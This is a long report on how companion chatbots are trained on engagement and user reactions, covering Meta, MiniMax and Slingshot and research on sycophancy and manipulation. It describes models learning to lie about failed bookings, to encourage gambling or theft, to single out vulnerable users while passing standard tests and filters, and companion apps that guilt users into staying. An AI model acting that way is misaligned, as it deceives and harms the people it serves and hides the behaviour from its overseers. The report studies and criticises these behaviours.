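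Reinforcement learning comes last and focuses on engagement. Meta applies GRPO to the next reply in real conversations, using the preference model's scores as the reward. It originally used a form of DPO, but switched after a test in which GRPO raised one engagement measure by a further 1.5 percent. Training on conversations with the latest version instead of older versions had a larger effect, raising another measure by 10.6 percent.

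This training rewards one reply at a time, based on how engaging the reply looks at that point. Nothing that happens later in the conversation, or later that week, changes the reward.

Even the choice of training conversations can bias the model. Meta wanted to train on difficult conversations and at first selected those with low average scores. But long conversations tended to score low regardless of quality, and role-play and romance made up four times their normal share of the selection. The team now picks conversations in which the scores of the possible replies vary most.

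### Engagement breadth and depth

Before a full release, Meta gives the new version to a random group of users, typically 10 percent of traffic, and compares them for seven days with an equal group on the current version. It reports two measures:

breadth = average over all users of (days active / days in the test)

depth = total engagement / number of users with any engagement

Nie and colleagues do not define exactly what counts as engagement, though their appendix mentions "total sends" as an example. Counting messages, five invented users might look like this after a week:

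| User | Days active | Messages sent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 7 | 140 |
| Ben | 3 | 30 |
| Chloe | 3 | 20 |
| Dev | 1 | 10 |
| Ema | 0 | 0 |

The five users were active on 14 of 35 possible user-days, so breadth is 14/35, or 0.40. They sent 200 messages, and four of them sent at least one, so depth is 200/4, or 50.

Meta's best results were an 8.8 percent gain in breadth and a 19.4 percent gain in depth, from two different versions. In this group, one more active day for any user would raise breadth by about 7 percent. A 19.4 percent gain in depth would take about 39 more messages. The average would be the same whether all four active users sent some of them or Ana sent them all, going from 20 messages a day to more than 25.

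Depth can also fall when a product is doing well. If Ema tries the product on one day and sends five messages, breadth rises to 0.43 and the total rises to 205 messages, but depth drops to 41 because the messages are now averaged over five active users. This makes a change in depth harder to interpret than a change in breadth, even though Meta assigns users at random.

### What the A/B tests found

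The table shows how much each measure changed compared with the version then in use. The last column is the win rate, the share of test prompts from user traffic on which the reward model scored the new version's reply higher than the old version's.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% |
| V9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% |
| V10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% |
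| V11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% |
| V12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% |
| V15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% |

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight versions as improvements on both measures, which is a slight overcount because V8's breadth fell. Only V10, V11, V13 and V14 had statistically significant gains on both measures.

Some of the gains came from images. Letting characters generate images on request raised breadth by 1.7 percent over a text-only version, which is about all of V9's gain. In V10, characters began sending images without being asked, and Nie and colleagues call this the main driver of engagement in that version. The later, larger gains have no such simple explanation. They are fairly strong evidence that this kind of training can make people use a companion more, at least for a week, which is too short to separate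 a lasting habit from curiosity about a new version.

V12 was trained too hard against a reward model. It had the highest win rate on user traffic, but users sent less and came back no more often. On prompts from Meta's internal testers, its win rate was only 43.7 percent. Nie and colleagues conclude that the policy had begun producing responses that the reward model could not score reliably. They now treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning, and they advise keeping the win rate below 65 percent and ideally near 60.

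The 65 percent limit is a rough guide at best, since V14 exceeded it, at 68.1 percent, and still had the largest gain in breadth. V14's win rate on internal prompts was 57.3 percent, so the gap between its two figures was much smaller than V12's. That gap may be a more useful warning sign than the limit.

Meta did not measure users' wellbeing or dependence for any of the 15 versions. Nie and colleagues track needless refusals, reply length, emojis, positive tone, preachiness, how closely replies follow the character description, and scores on mathematics and coding tests. They also screen for unsafe content. The report and its appendix do not cover loneliness, sleep, time with other people or whether users wanted to cut down. The A/B tests count a nightly chat as a success whether the user enjoys it or has given up seeing friends for it.

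### Why Meta did not reward thumbs-ups directly

Meta had millions of real conversations to learn from, but Nie and colleagues judged the user-signal models unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning because users' reactions depended on too many things besides the quality of the reply.

One problem was that users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the character was thanking them, flattering them or wishing them goodnight. A model trained on these reactions learns to give flattering endings a high score, a problem similar to the sycophancy that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT. Users also rarely gave clarifying questions a thumbs-up, saving it for the final answer, so the model favoured wordy answers over questions.

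The model could also take the shortcut of recognising the activity, such as romantic role-play or an image request, and ignoring the reply. This could predict reactions fairly well because the balance of positive and negative reactions differed between activities. The model also relied too heavily on whether the user had seemed happy earlier in the conversation.

Ordinary users' reactions still influence the model indirectly. When Meta ranks replies for rejection sampling, it adds the predicted chances of a thumbs-up and of another message within ten minutes. A reply likely to keep the user writing therefore has a better chance of becoming a training example.

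Correcting the reward model does not remove every unwanted behavior either. In one experiment, the team hid all emojis from the reward model during scoring. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, because the policy copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

Another team at Meta used reactions directly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta AI, the company's general assistant, with a reward for predicted heart reactions and separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

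### MiniMax's proxy users

MiniMax built M2-her (2026) for its apps Talkie and Xingye. Until mid-2024 it judged new models by A/B tests that measured how long users stayed with the product, how long their sessions lasted and how many turns they took. According to MiniMax's *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live*, these tests often took a week or more and were especially difficult with long-term users, because a new model could make a familiar character sound like someone else. Some users complained on social media or switched back to the old version.

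MiniMax built Role-Play Bench to move faster. Models play both the character and the user for 100 turns, and a language-model judge looks for mistakes. The company reasons that people disagree about which reply is best but mostly agree about which replies are wrong. For example, a character who hides affection behind rudeness could answer "Do you like me?" in many ways, but a simple yes would be out of character.

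The judge penalises contradictions, repetition and replies that speak for the user. It also penalises "AI Silence", meaning a reply that gives the user nothing to respond to, such as a long description in which nobody speaks. That is reasonable for interactive fiction, but the benchmark has no specific penalty for a character who keeps talking when the user wants to leave. Choosing models by this benchmark therefore probably favours those that keep conversations open.

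M2-her came first overall on the benchmark and fifth for storytelling. MiniMax reports that the scores correlate closely with results in the live product, but gives no figure for the correlation.

In the first of M2-her's two training phases, pairs of language models write conversations between a character and a user. A reward model picks the best candidates, and another model regularly rewrites recent passages to fix errors and improve the plot. A planning program checks for dull stretches and suggests new events.

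In the second phase, MiniMax trains on the behaviour of a large team of annotators who use the live product as "proxy users", although it writes about users who "vote with their behavior". The company records when the annotators regenerate, like or dislike a reply, how long their sessions last and how many turns they take.

The company found that users press the regenerate button mostly at turning points, such as a confession of love, when they want the moment to be perfect. This complicates Chai's rule that a regenerated reply is a bad one, since users may regenerate even a good reply at such moments.

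MiniMax also found that session duration predicted satisfaction well and turn count predicted it less well. It does not explain how it measured satisfaction. A long session by a paid annotator may mean something different from a long session by someone chatting for fun or because they can't sleep.

Earlier models trained on raw signals learned to produce clickbait or drifted towards bland, average replies. MiniMax now groups annotators by activity, style and time of day to correct for their habits, and removes outliers. It also discards signals attached to low-quality replies, since people sometimes engage with broken text because it is funny. During reinforcement learning, it monitors how varied the model's replies are and stops training when the variety drops sharply. Overfitting often begins by the second pass through the data.

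### The three companies compared

| | Chai (2023) | Meta (2024–25) | MiniMax (M2-her) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main signal | Whether users write again or regenerate | Annotators' choice of the more engaging reply | Annotators' regenerations, likes, dislikes and session length |
| Use of the signal | Picks one of four replies | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning |
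| Protection against reward hacking | Model's weights stay the same | Limits on win rates, checks on style | Filtering, minimum quality, early stopping |
| Published live results | Retention on day 30 up 30% | Breadth up to 8.8% and depth up to 19.4% higher over 7 days | None |
| Measure of wellbeing or dependence | None | None | None |

Only Chai trained its reward model mainly on what ordinary users did. Meta and MiniMax both found such data too noisy and rely mostly on annotators. Their safeguards are meant to keep the model engaging and varied, so they would not reject a well-written reply that keeps a lonely user up all night.

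### Rewarding several behaviours at once

Slingshot AI, which makes the mental-health chatbot Ash, has tried to train for return visits without rewarding them alone. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, built a model that reads a conversation and predicts 39 things about the user's later behaviour. These include returning within some number of days, gaining an insight, thanking the chatbot and complaining about it. A reply's value is the weighted sum

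value = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where each p is the predicted probability of a behaviour and each w is a weight, positive for behaviours the developers want and negative for those they don't. The team chose the weights by hand.

They first compared different weightings of the reward signals in simulated conversations. Rewarding only predicted return visits worked poorly because one reply hardly changes whether someone comes back next week, so the candidate replies all scored about the same. A mix of 26 signals raised predicted retention about twice as much as that did. Rewarding only the user's agreement did almost as well as the mix, but the simulated users wrote shorter messages and disclosed less. Rewarding long messages from users led the simulated users to dwell on their distress.

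The team used the mix to pick good and bad replies, then trained a new model on the pairs. In a three-week A/B test with about 6,700 users in each group, the share who returned the next day rose by 2.15 percentage points, and the share who returned after a week rose by 2.60 points. Users also expressed more positive feelings and more insights.

This comes closer to measuring welfare than anything in the table above, although language models inferred the feelings and insights from users' messages. Zhu and colleagues did not measure depression in the test because too few users complete the questionnaires. Better-sounding conversations are encouraging, but weak evidence that anyone's health improved.

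### What other companies have disclosed

Character.AI has published much less about how it trains on users' behaviour. The venture capital firm a16z, in *Investing in Character.AI* (2023), praised companies that can create a "magical data feedback loop" by feeding user engagement back into their models. This is an investor's view of the opportunity and does not establish what Character.AI did. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Character.AI said in August 2024 that it would make more use of other companies' models and devote more resources to post-training.

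The trade site Blockchain News reported in November 2025 that Kaiju, Character.AI's own family of models, went through "reinforcement learning based on user feedback" as part of its safety process. The report does not specify whether the feedback was ratings, regenerations or something else. Most of the technical detail about Kaiju concerns speed and memory use, judging by the profile in AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment*.

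The main public detail about Replika's methods is still that, after 2021, it used a dataset of up-votes to help select replies. Nie and colleagues describe the methods of both Replika and Character.AI as opaque.

Researchers can try to infer from transcripts what a chatbot was trained to do. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) applies inverse reinforcement learning to conversations with Replika, Character.AI and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, looking for the reward that would best explain each chatbot's behaviour. Character.AI showed no dominant way of responding to vulnerable users, probably because the data combined many characters written by different people. The inferred reward summarises how a chatbot behaves, but it may not resemble the one used in training. If a user's persona prompt tells a character to be clingy, the inferred reward will favour clinginess even if the company never trained for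 it.

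## What do models learn when users' reactions are the reward?

Chai, Meta and MiniMax mostly report whether users wrote more or came back, and say less about how their chatbots' behaviour changed. Other researchers have trained or selected models on users' reactions and then examined the replies. In some of these experiments, the model learned to lie to users or encourage their harmful habits.

### Training on simulated thumbs-ups

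The most detailed experiment is in Williams, Carroll and colleagues' *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta that had already been through safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, another language model rated its replies from the user's point of view, and the researchers trained the model on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations before starting the next round.

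The simulated user, a language model, rated each reply from 1 to 10. The model assigned a probability to every possible rating, and the researchers used those probabilities to compute a weighted average. For example, a 60 percent chance of an 8 and a 40 percent chance of a 6 would give 7.2. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs, so 160 conversations supplied ten of each.

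The training algorithm, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), suits this kind of feedback because it learns from single replies. It raises the score of replies with a thumbs-up and lowers the score of replies with a thumbs-down. DPO uses the same score but needs two replies to the same message, and a user who presses thumbs-up has usually seen only one.

Williams and colleagues built four environments, with about 128,000 opening situations between them:

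| Environment | The user's situation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy-talk | Wants to give in to a harmful urge, such as gambling, drinking or theft | Encouragement | To encourage the user and leave out the dangers |
| Booking-assistance | Wants a ticket, room or table, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Not mentioning the error | To lie that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
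| Action-advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user tries it and enjoys it, which improves later ratings | To play down the risks and nudge the user towards it |
| Political-questions | Asks about a political topic in a way that reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

The starting model behaved well almost everywhere except in some action-advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one therapy-talk conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit is thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model's reply calls the plan clever and the theft a loan, and advises her to keep the inventory accurate so that nobody notices.

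The model learned to write such replies without being shown examples. Its replies varied slightly each time, the more permissive ones got better ratings, and each round of training started from the model produced by the previous one. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often included plans to deceive the user for the user's own benefit. This is weak evidence that the model intended to manipulate users, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at a reply.

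### How the model found vulnerable users

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. That is unrealistic for therapy-talk, since many people would rate an uncomfortable truth more highly. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed users who rewarded harmful replies, whom they call "gameable", with users who rated such replies poorly. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

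The model could tell gameable users from the others because each conversation began with a memory note, like those some chatbots keep about their users. The note gave the user's age, job, problem and character traits. It implied that gameable users were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions.

Such an obvious clue turned out to be unnecessary. In further experiments, half the users were gameable and the researchers changed what distinguished them:

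- When gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than with the original notes. The researchers suspect that describing a user as gullible makes a model more careful at first.
- When there was no note and the users' messages differed only subtly, the model struggled to tell them apart after one message but had no trouble after two.
- When the opening messages were identical, the model had to go by how the user responded. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with other users.

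Some invented ratings show why targeting pays:

| | Gameable user | Other user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful reply | 9 | 2 |
| Good reply | 4 | 8 |

If 2 percent of users are gameable, giving everyone good replies earns an average rating of 7.92, and giving everyone harmful replies earns 2.14. Giving harmful replies only to gameable users earns 8.02. A developer watching the average would see it rise by 0.10 and might take that for a small improvement.

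The model does not need to be certain about a user. If p is the probability that this user is gameable, given everything in the conversation so far, a harmful reply has the higher expected rating when

9p + 2(1 − p) > 4p + 8(1 − p)

which means p above 6/11, or about 55 percent. A clear memory note puts a few users far above that line and leaves the rest near zero. With vaguer clues, some ordinary users end up above it too, which is probably why a fifth of the conversations with them turned harmful when the openings were identical. A companion chatbot that remembers months of conversation has much more to go on than a few lines of notes.

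### Why tests and filters missed it

Williams and colleagues gave the trained models two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. One sycophancy test adds the user's guess to a quiz question and checks whether the model's answer changes. The other asks for feedback on a poem, argument or mathematical solution and checks whether the model praises the work more when the user claims to like it or to have written it. The toxicity test has the model finish incomplete sentences.

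Training often had no effect on test scores, even when every user in training was gameable. When 2 percent were gameable, the therapy-talk model scored the same as the starting model. None of these tests includes a dependent user asking for permission to gamble, so they never trigger the behaviour the model learned for such users.

Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up 75 percent of it. They did improve the benchmark scores, which in therapy-talk made the model look safer while it remained about as harmful.

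The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked well in every case.

In therapy-talk and political-questions, the filter removed the worst conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In booking-assistance, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, so the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge rarely caught this, although the researchers had told it that users could not see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

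### Would real users teach the same thing?

The main objection to these results is that the researchers built the outcome into the experiment. The users were language models with instructions on how to react, the booking tool always failed, and harmful choices in action-advice turned out well. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, but reply that they wanted to show what can happen, not how often it does, and that the 2 percent result makes the realism of the average user less important. Testing such a model on real people would be expensive and hard to justify ethically. They also cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that training on human feedback led models to mislead real annotators about factual and coding questions.

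The reply is a good answer to the objection that most people are not like this, but a weaker one to the objection that real feedback is noisy. In the simulations, gameable users consistently rewarded harmful replies, a reliable clue usually identified them, and every conversation had a rating. Real reactions are rarer and noisier. When Han and colleagues trained Meta AI on heart reactions, only about one message in a thousand had one. Companies have far more conversations to learn from, which may or may not make up for this.

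Han and colleagues' experiment is the closest of these studies to a test on real users. They weighted predicted hearts at 0.1 or 0.3, helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. They then compared both versions with one that ignored hearts. In a live test with at least a million messages per version, hearts rose by 9.7 percent with the lower weight and 28 percent with the higher one. The largest increases were in emotional uses such as role-play, relationship support and companionship.

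The model became more cheerful, asked about half as many follow-up questions and started saying goodbye for no reason. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 percent to 2.8 percent with the higher weight, because users often leave a heart at the end of a chat. Helpfulness scores fell by 4 percent with the lower weight and 16 percent with the higher one, and safety scores also fell. This is reward hacking on a real product, but much milder than anything in the simulations. Han and colleagues broke their results down by type of conversation and not by how vulnerable the user was, so they could have missed harm targeted at vulnerable users.

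There is better evidence that real users sometimes approve of replies that could harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. Conversations with moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

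Ratings did reflect the harm when users noticed it. When users regretted sending messages that Claude wrote for them, or acting on its advice in other ways, their conversations had far fewer thumbs-ups than average. But when users had adopted a false belief and showed no sign of doubting it, thumbs-ups were again above average. These are correlations, so they do not show how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

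Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 messages to invite disempowering answers and used the model to choose among up to 32 replies to each. Choosing from more replies did not much change how common disempowering answers were. A broad reward may therefore not make the problem worse, but it may not correct it either.

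### Rewarding a reply, a long message or joy

Different user reactions can push a model in different directions. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2024), Pang, Roller and colleagues compared several reactions using 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot, a social chatbot that Meta had put online. For each reaction, they trained a small model to predict it, then used that model to choose among 20 candidate replies (best-of-N sampling).

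Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's usual ones. A language model checked whether the replies were controversial or unfriendly, and its judgements matched the researchers' more than 90 percent of the time. The last column below shows the share of comparisons that the chosen replies won minus the share they lost.

| Signal used to choose replies | Controversial | Unfriendly | Wins minus losses |
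| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.0% | 9.0% | – |
| User writes back | 24.5% | 12.5% | −1.0 points |
| User writes back with at least 20 words | 17.0% | 12.5% | +12.0 points |
| User writes at least 5 words with positive sentiment | 9.5% | 6.0% | +6.5 points |
| User writes at least 5 words and sounds joyful | 8.5% | 6.0% | +9.5 points |

Choosing replies that would keep the user writing made controversial replies more common, possibly because provoked users want to answer back. The crowdworkers judged the resulting replies to be no better. Choosing replies that would make the user sound joyful halved the share of controversial replies and clearly improved the replies overall.

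The percentages are all multiples of half a point, which suggests each is based on about 200 replies. If so, the drop from 17 to 8.5 percent is unlikely to be chance, but the rise from 9 to 12.5 percent in unfriendly replies could well be.

Pang and colleagues rewarded one more message from the user, or a longer one. They also tried to predict how many more messages the user would send, but could not train a model that did it well. The experiment therefore does not show that rewarding long conversations makes chatbots hostile, though it is often summarised that way.

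Joy looks like the better signal here, but the test did not measure sycophancy, and the simulated users in therapy-talk were also pleased with the responses. Pang and colleagues note that avoiding controversy could keep a chatbot from discussing serious subjects such as injustice or a user's bad experiences.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI had changed the reward used to train the model, and within days it had to undo the change. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

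The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, more recent data, and an added reward based on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In an early assessment, OpenAI says it believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It believes the thumbs data probably added to the shift toward sycophancy, since users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. OpenAI gives no results for a version without the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the shift that data caused.

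OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the positive test results over the testers' impressions.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In its later account, it promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good.

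The episode supports part of Williams and colleagues' argument. Adding users' ratings to the reward appears to have made a widely used model more sycophantic, and the usual tests missed it. People noticed the problem quickly, though, because the flattery was so widespread. If the new version had flattered only a small, dependent group, far fewer people could have noticed.

### Do people prefer flattery?

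Both the simulations and OpenAI's explanation assume that people reward replies that flatter them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., *Science*, March 2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where online commenters had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

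Participants rated the sycophantic replies as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The replies also changed how they saw the conflict:

| Effect of sycophantic replies | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

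The effects were smallest with real conflicts, but that test was the most realistic and involved only one short chat. A warm, human-like style made no significant difference to either effect compared with a neutral one, so the effects seem to come from taking the user's side.

Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 leading models and found that they approved of users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. When members of a Reddit forum had decided that the writer of a post was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time on average.

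Not all users like being flattered by a chatbot. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Many users found the praise irritating and had worked out ways to detect or reduce it. Others, especially people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation, sought affirmation. Reddit users who discuss sycophancy are not typical of all users, but the split matters for training because a model that could tell these groups apart would get the best ratings by being blunt with the first and flattering the second.

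Models already respond differently depending on the user's mood. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, asked seven models to judge someone's behaviour, then presented the same story as the user's own. The models dropped between 28 and 46 percent of their critical judgements when they answered the user directly. Most dropped even more when told about the user's feelings, especially loneliness or distress. The models often avoided giving an opinion rather than openly agreeing. The study tested finished models, so it cannot show whether rewards based on users' reactions caused the behaviour.

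### What training for warmth costs

Companion developers also train chatbots for warmth directly, without using users' reactions as the reward. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, April 2026) measured how this training affects accuracy. The researchers rewrote chatbot replies to sound warmer while trying to keep the content the same, then used supervised fine-tuning to train five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

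The warm models had higher error rates on all four sets of questions, by 8.6 percentage points for medical knowledge, 8.4 for common misconceptions, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for general knowledge. The average increase was 7.4 points, or about 60 percent in relative terms. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above this average.

The users who most needed an accurate answer were often worse off. When users expressed sadness along with their question, the gap in error rates between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points. When users suggested a wrong answer, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. Scores on broad tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except that the smallest model's knowledge score dropped, so a developer who relied on those tests would probably have missed the problem.

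To test whether fine-tuning itself caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. Changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease. This is good evidence that something about the warm style causes the errors, although warm and cold replies may differ in other ways too.

It is less clear whether warmth also makes models easier to misuse. The warm models in this study refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. But Cheung and Yang (2026) found in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* that warmth training made models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are messages designed to get around a model's safety training. They suggest that the choice of training examples may be part of the problem, and propose using conversations in which a disagreeable user receives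 a warm, calming reply.

These experiments used imitation, not reinforcement learning, so they do not show what models learn from users' reactions. But when Han and colleagues rewarded a model for hearts, it also became more cheerful and less helpful. A company that rewards hearts may get the drawbacks of warmth training without choosing to train for warmth.

### One reply, one conversation or many months

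Meta's main reward, the judges in the previous sections and the simplest simulations all score one reply at a time. Training can also take later reactions into account by maximising a sum:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the user's reaction to this reply, r₂ is the reaction to the next one, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later reactions count. If γ is 0, only the reaction to this reply counts.

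Suppose, with invented numbers, that a companion chatbot is warm three evenings in a row and the user's reactions score 7, 7 and 7. If it is instead cold on the first evening and makes up afterwards, the scores are 3, 10 and 10, because the user is relieved. Training on single replies favours warmth, since 7 beats 3 on the first evening. With a discount factor γ of 1, the cold strategy earns 23 in total and the warm one 21. The cold strategy earns more whenever γ is above about 0.76.

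Single-reply training can therefore produce flattery, false reassurance, provocation and unnecessary goodbyes, because each can improve the user's next reaction. It might also make someone dependent by accident, if getting pleasing replies every night has that effect. Training over whole conversations or months could reward strategies that improve reactions only later, such as withholding affection, discouraging other friendships or gradually changing what the user wants.

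The distinction between the two depends on the score as well as the algorithm. Slingshot trained on predicted return visits. This still selects one reply at a time, but it can favour a reply that disappoints the user now if the reward model has learned that such replies bring people back.

So far, there is little evidence that models learn longer-term strategies. In Williams and colleagues' two-turn action-advice conversations, the model learned to influence what users did in order to get better ratings later. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and the harm did not clearly increase. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. Han and colleagues found that long-term outcomes such as retention are hard to predict from replies, which fits Slingshot's trouble with rewarding return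 visits alone.

Companies can get around this difficulty by comparing finished models. Meta's A/B tests last a week, and Chai has run one for 30 days. If one version made users more dependent and they came back more often as a result, the test would favour it even though nobody had trained it to create dependence. Choosing among a dozen or so versions shapes a model much less than reinforcement learning on millions of replies, but it selects directly for whether people return.

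## Do deployed companions manipulate their users, and is training the cause?

Researchers running a simulation choose the reward and can watch the model learn to manipulate. Outsiders studying a commercial companion see only its replies and rarely know what reward was used to train it, so evidence that it manipulates users is not by itself evidence that training caused the manipulation.

### Four tests of manipulation

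*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews existing definitions of manipulation and identifies four elements they draw on. Each element is hard to apply, so the paper does not combine them into one definition, but each can serve as a test.

| Test | Question | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incentive | Does influencing the user raise the system's reward in training? | A system may ignore an incentive, or manipulate without one |
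| Intent | Does the system act as if it were planning how its influence will serve a goal? | Researchers do not agree on how to measure this |
| Covertness | Is the user unaware of how the system is trying to influence them? | Users may be wrong about this, and asking them can prompt a yes |
| Harm | Is the user worse off than they would have been otherwise? | Someone has to decide what counts as worse |

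A system can have intent in the sense used here without having a mind. One sign of it would be that the system changes its behaviour when circumstances change, in whatever way keeps its influence over the person. Manipulation is also covert, which distinguishes it from persuasion, where the person knows about the influence and accepts it, and from coercion, where the person knows about it but does not accept it.

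### How companions answer a goodbye

The best evidence on deployed products comes from De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They noticed that people often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app, and that farewell signals to the app that they are about to leave. In three collections of conversations, between 11.5 and 23 percent contained a farewell, rising to more than half among the longest conversations.

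The team audited six apps, including Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose). They used GPT-4o to simulate a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then sent a prewritten farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." Two researchers classified 200 replies from each app.

| App | Replies that used a manipulative tactic |
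| --- | --- |
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's average of 37.4 percent excludes Flourish; including it lowers the average to 31 percent. Only the apps' side of the conversations was real, despite the phrase "real farewells" in the abstract's description of the 1,200 exchanges.

The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. The most common, used in 34 percent of them, was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies expressed hurt at being abandoned, pressed the user to answer a question, hinted at something the user would miss, described physically holding the user back, or carried on as if the user had not said goodbye. These replies came after four exchanges in a new chat, so the tactics did not depend on a long relationship.

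### Why people stayed

De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of the tactics on people, leaving out the one in which the chatbot ignores the user's goodbye. In the main experiment, 1,161 adults talked for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4. The researchers told them to say goodbye, and Jessie replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of the five tactics. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read a short exchange from an invented app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

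| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint at something the user will miss | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Hurt at being abandoned | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The claim that manipulative farewells raise engagement up to 14-fold comes from comparing the hint ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") with the neutral goodbye. The multiple is so large because hardly anyone wrote back after the neutral goodbye. In absolute terms, people sent three or four messages after the hint, about 17 words in all, and stayed an extra 82 seconds.

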